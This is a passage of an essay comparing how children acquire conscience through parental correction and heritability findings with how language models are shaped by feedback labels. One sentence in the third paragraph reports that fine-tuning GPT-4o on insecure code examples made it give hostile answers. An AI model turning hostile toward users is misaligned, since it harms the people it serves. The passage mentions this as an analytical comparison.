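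Dahl thinks that mothers' extra insistence on not hurting others helps children recognise a special kind of rule. This seems to conflict with the finding about power assertion, but Dahl compared situations within the same families, whereas Kochanska and Aksan compared different families. A mother may be gentle about crayons and firm about biting, and her firmness may work because it is unusual.

Kochanska and Aksan also separate *committed compliance*, where a child goes along with a parent eagerly, from compliance that lasts only as long as the pressure does. Children who showed more committed compliance behaved better when no adult was watching. Dahl's compliance figures don't distinguish between the two, and neither does a count of corrections. If power assertion does weaken conscience, a parent who corrects more often by force will give the child more feedback while teaching her less,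 so a higher count wouldn't necessarily mean more moral training.

The quality of feedback matters for models too, but for other reasons. The examples of insecure code made GPT-4o give hostile answers because of what they implied about their author. There is no comparable evidence that anything like trust in the rater changes a label's effect. A mother's explanation can be roughly converted into an equivalent number of comparisons, but a warm relationship changes the effect of every correction she gives, so the two totals are not comparable on this point.

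### What twin and adoption studies measure

Byrnes bases much of his scepticism about parents' influence on research into heredity. He believes genes predict adult personality fairly well and that, within the normal range of homes, parenting makes little difference. As he recalls the findings, parenting can affect children's behaviour, but the effects fade once they grow up.

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in a trait comes from genes, from the environment that siblings share, and from everything else. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. In the simplest version, if $r_{\text{MZ}}$ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and $r_{\text{DZ}}$ the correlation between fraternal twins, the share of variation due to genes is

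$$A = 2\,(r_{\text{MZ}} - r_{\text{DZ}})$$

and the share due to the common environment is

$$C = 2\,r_{\text{DZ}} - r_{\text{MZ}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.50 for identical twins and 0.27 for fraternal twins. Genes then account for 46% of the variation and the shared environment for 4%. The other half comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including luck and measurement error. The estimate for the shared environment is sensitive to small errors. It would rise to 10% if the fraternal correlation were 0.30. Adoption studies offer a more direct check, because unrelated children who grow up together have only the environment in common. If they are hardly more alike as adults than strangers, the shared environment has had little lasting effect on the trait.

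The studies measure differences between people, so they can't show whether children could do without an upbringing. If all parents corrected their children equally often, correction would add nothing to $C$ even if every child needed it. In Hart and Risley's three groups of families, the average amount of approving and correcting feedback varied by a factor of 2.3. $C$ could be small because such variation makes little difference, even if a complete absence of feedback would be disastrous. Byrnes makes a similar exception for abuse and neglect.

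These studies also miss attitudes that change across a whole society. Byrnes notes that American opinion on gay marriage shifted within a few decades, too quickly for genes to explain. He uses this as evidence that adults keep learning, but it also shows that people can acquire moral views from a shared environment. Everyone in a twin sample experiences the same shift, so it adds little to the differences between families.

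A parent's influence can also be counted as part of the unshared environment, for example when she is strict with one child and lenient with the other. Genes can work through experience as well. A reader of Byrnes's essay gives the example of a child whose genes make her small and weak. She has more reason to fear big, aggressive people, so she may grow up more anxious. A twin study would attribute her anxiety to her genes, although she learned it.

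This evidence weakens the case for caring about moderate differences between a child's total and a model's, whichever is larger. If one child gets twice as much feedback as another and they turn out much the same, then finding that Llama 2 got twice as much as a child would tell us little. That inference is tentative, because twin studies record how alike siblings are but usually not how often anyone corrected them. Developers can investigate the question directly in models, as Meta did when it varied the amount of safety data for Llama 2.

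### Correction before and after learning the norms

A 14-month-old who hears "don't hit" has to learn the rule while she is still learning what the words mean, how hard her arm swings and that her brother feels pain. A language model has read many descriptions of violence and of people objecting to it before it receives its first comparison. The labels only have to make the model act on a norm it can already describe, which should take far fewer labels than teaching it the norm from scratch. In this respect, the model gets more feedback, relative to what it still has to learn, than the totals suggest.

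Early correction may have an advantage that the totals also leave out. Kochanska and Aksan found reliable differences in how children reacted to their own wrongdoing before the second birthday. Children also tended to show more guilt at 22 months if they and their mothers had enjoyed each other's company at 14 months. A child's conscience therefore starts to form while she knows very little, and what she learns afterwards can build on it. Aydin and colleagues' proposal would give models something similar, but testing it would require an experiment that compares the same guidance given early and late.

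Liu and colleagues found smaller effects in models that had been trained on more text. This could mean that later feedback has less influence, or that these models have fewer mistakes left to correct. Findings about grammar may also be a poor guide to how feedback affects conduct.

A model's training also ends, while a child keeps learning into adulthood. Byrnes thinks that people keep adjusting to whatever their inner rewards reinforce as they change friends, jobs and homes, so habits that suited their parents can disappear. Even ten minutes of hard thought changes a person's brain, but today's language models don't change their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while they answer a question. Unless the developer trains a model further, the effects of its last round of post-training stay in place, though a user's prompt can still bring out different behaviour.
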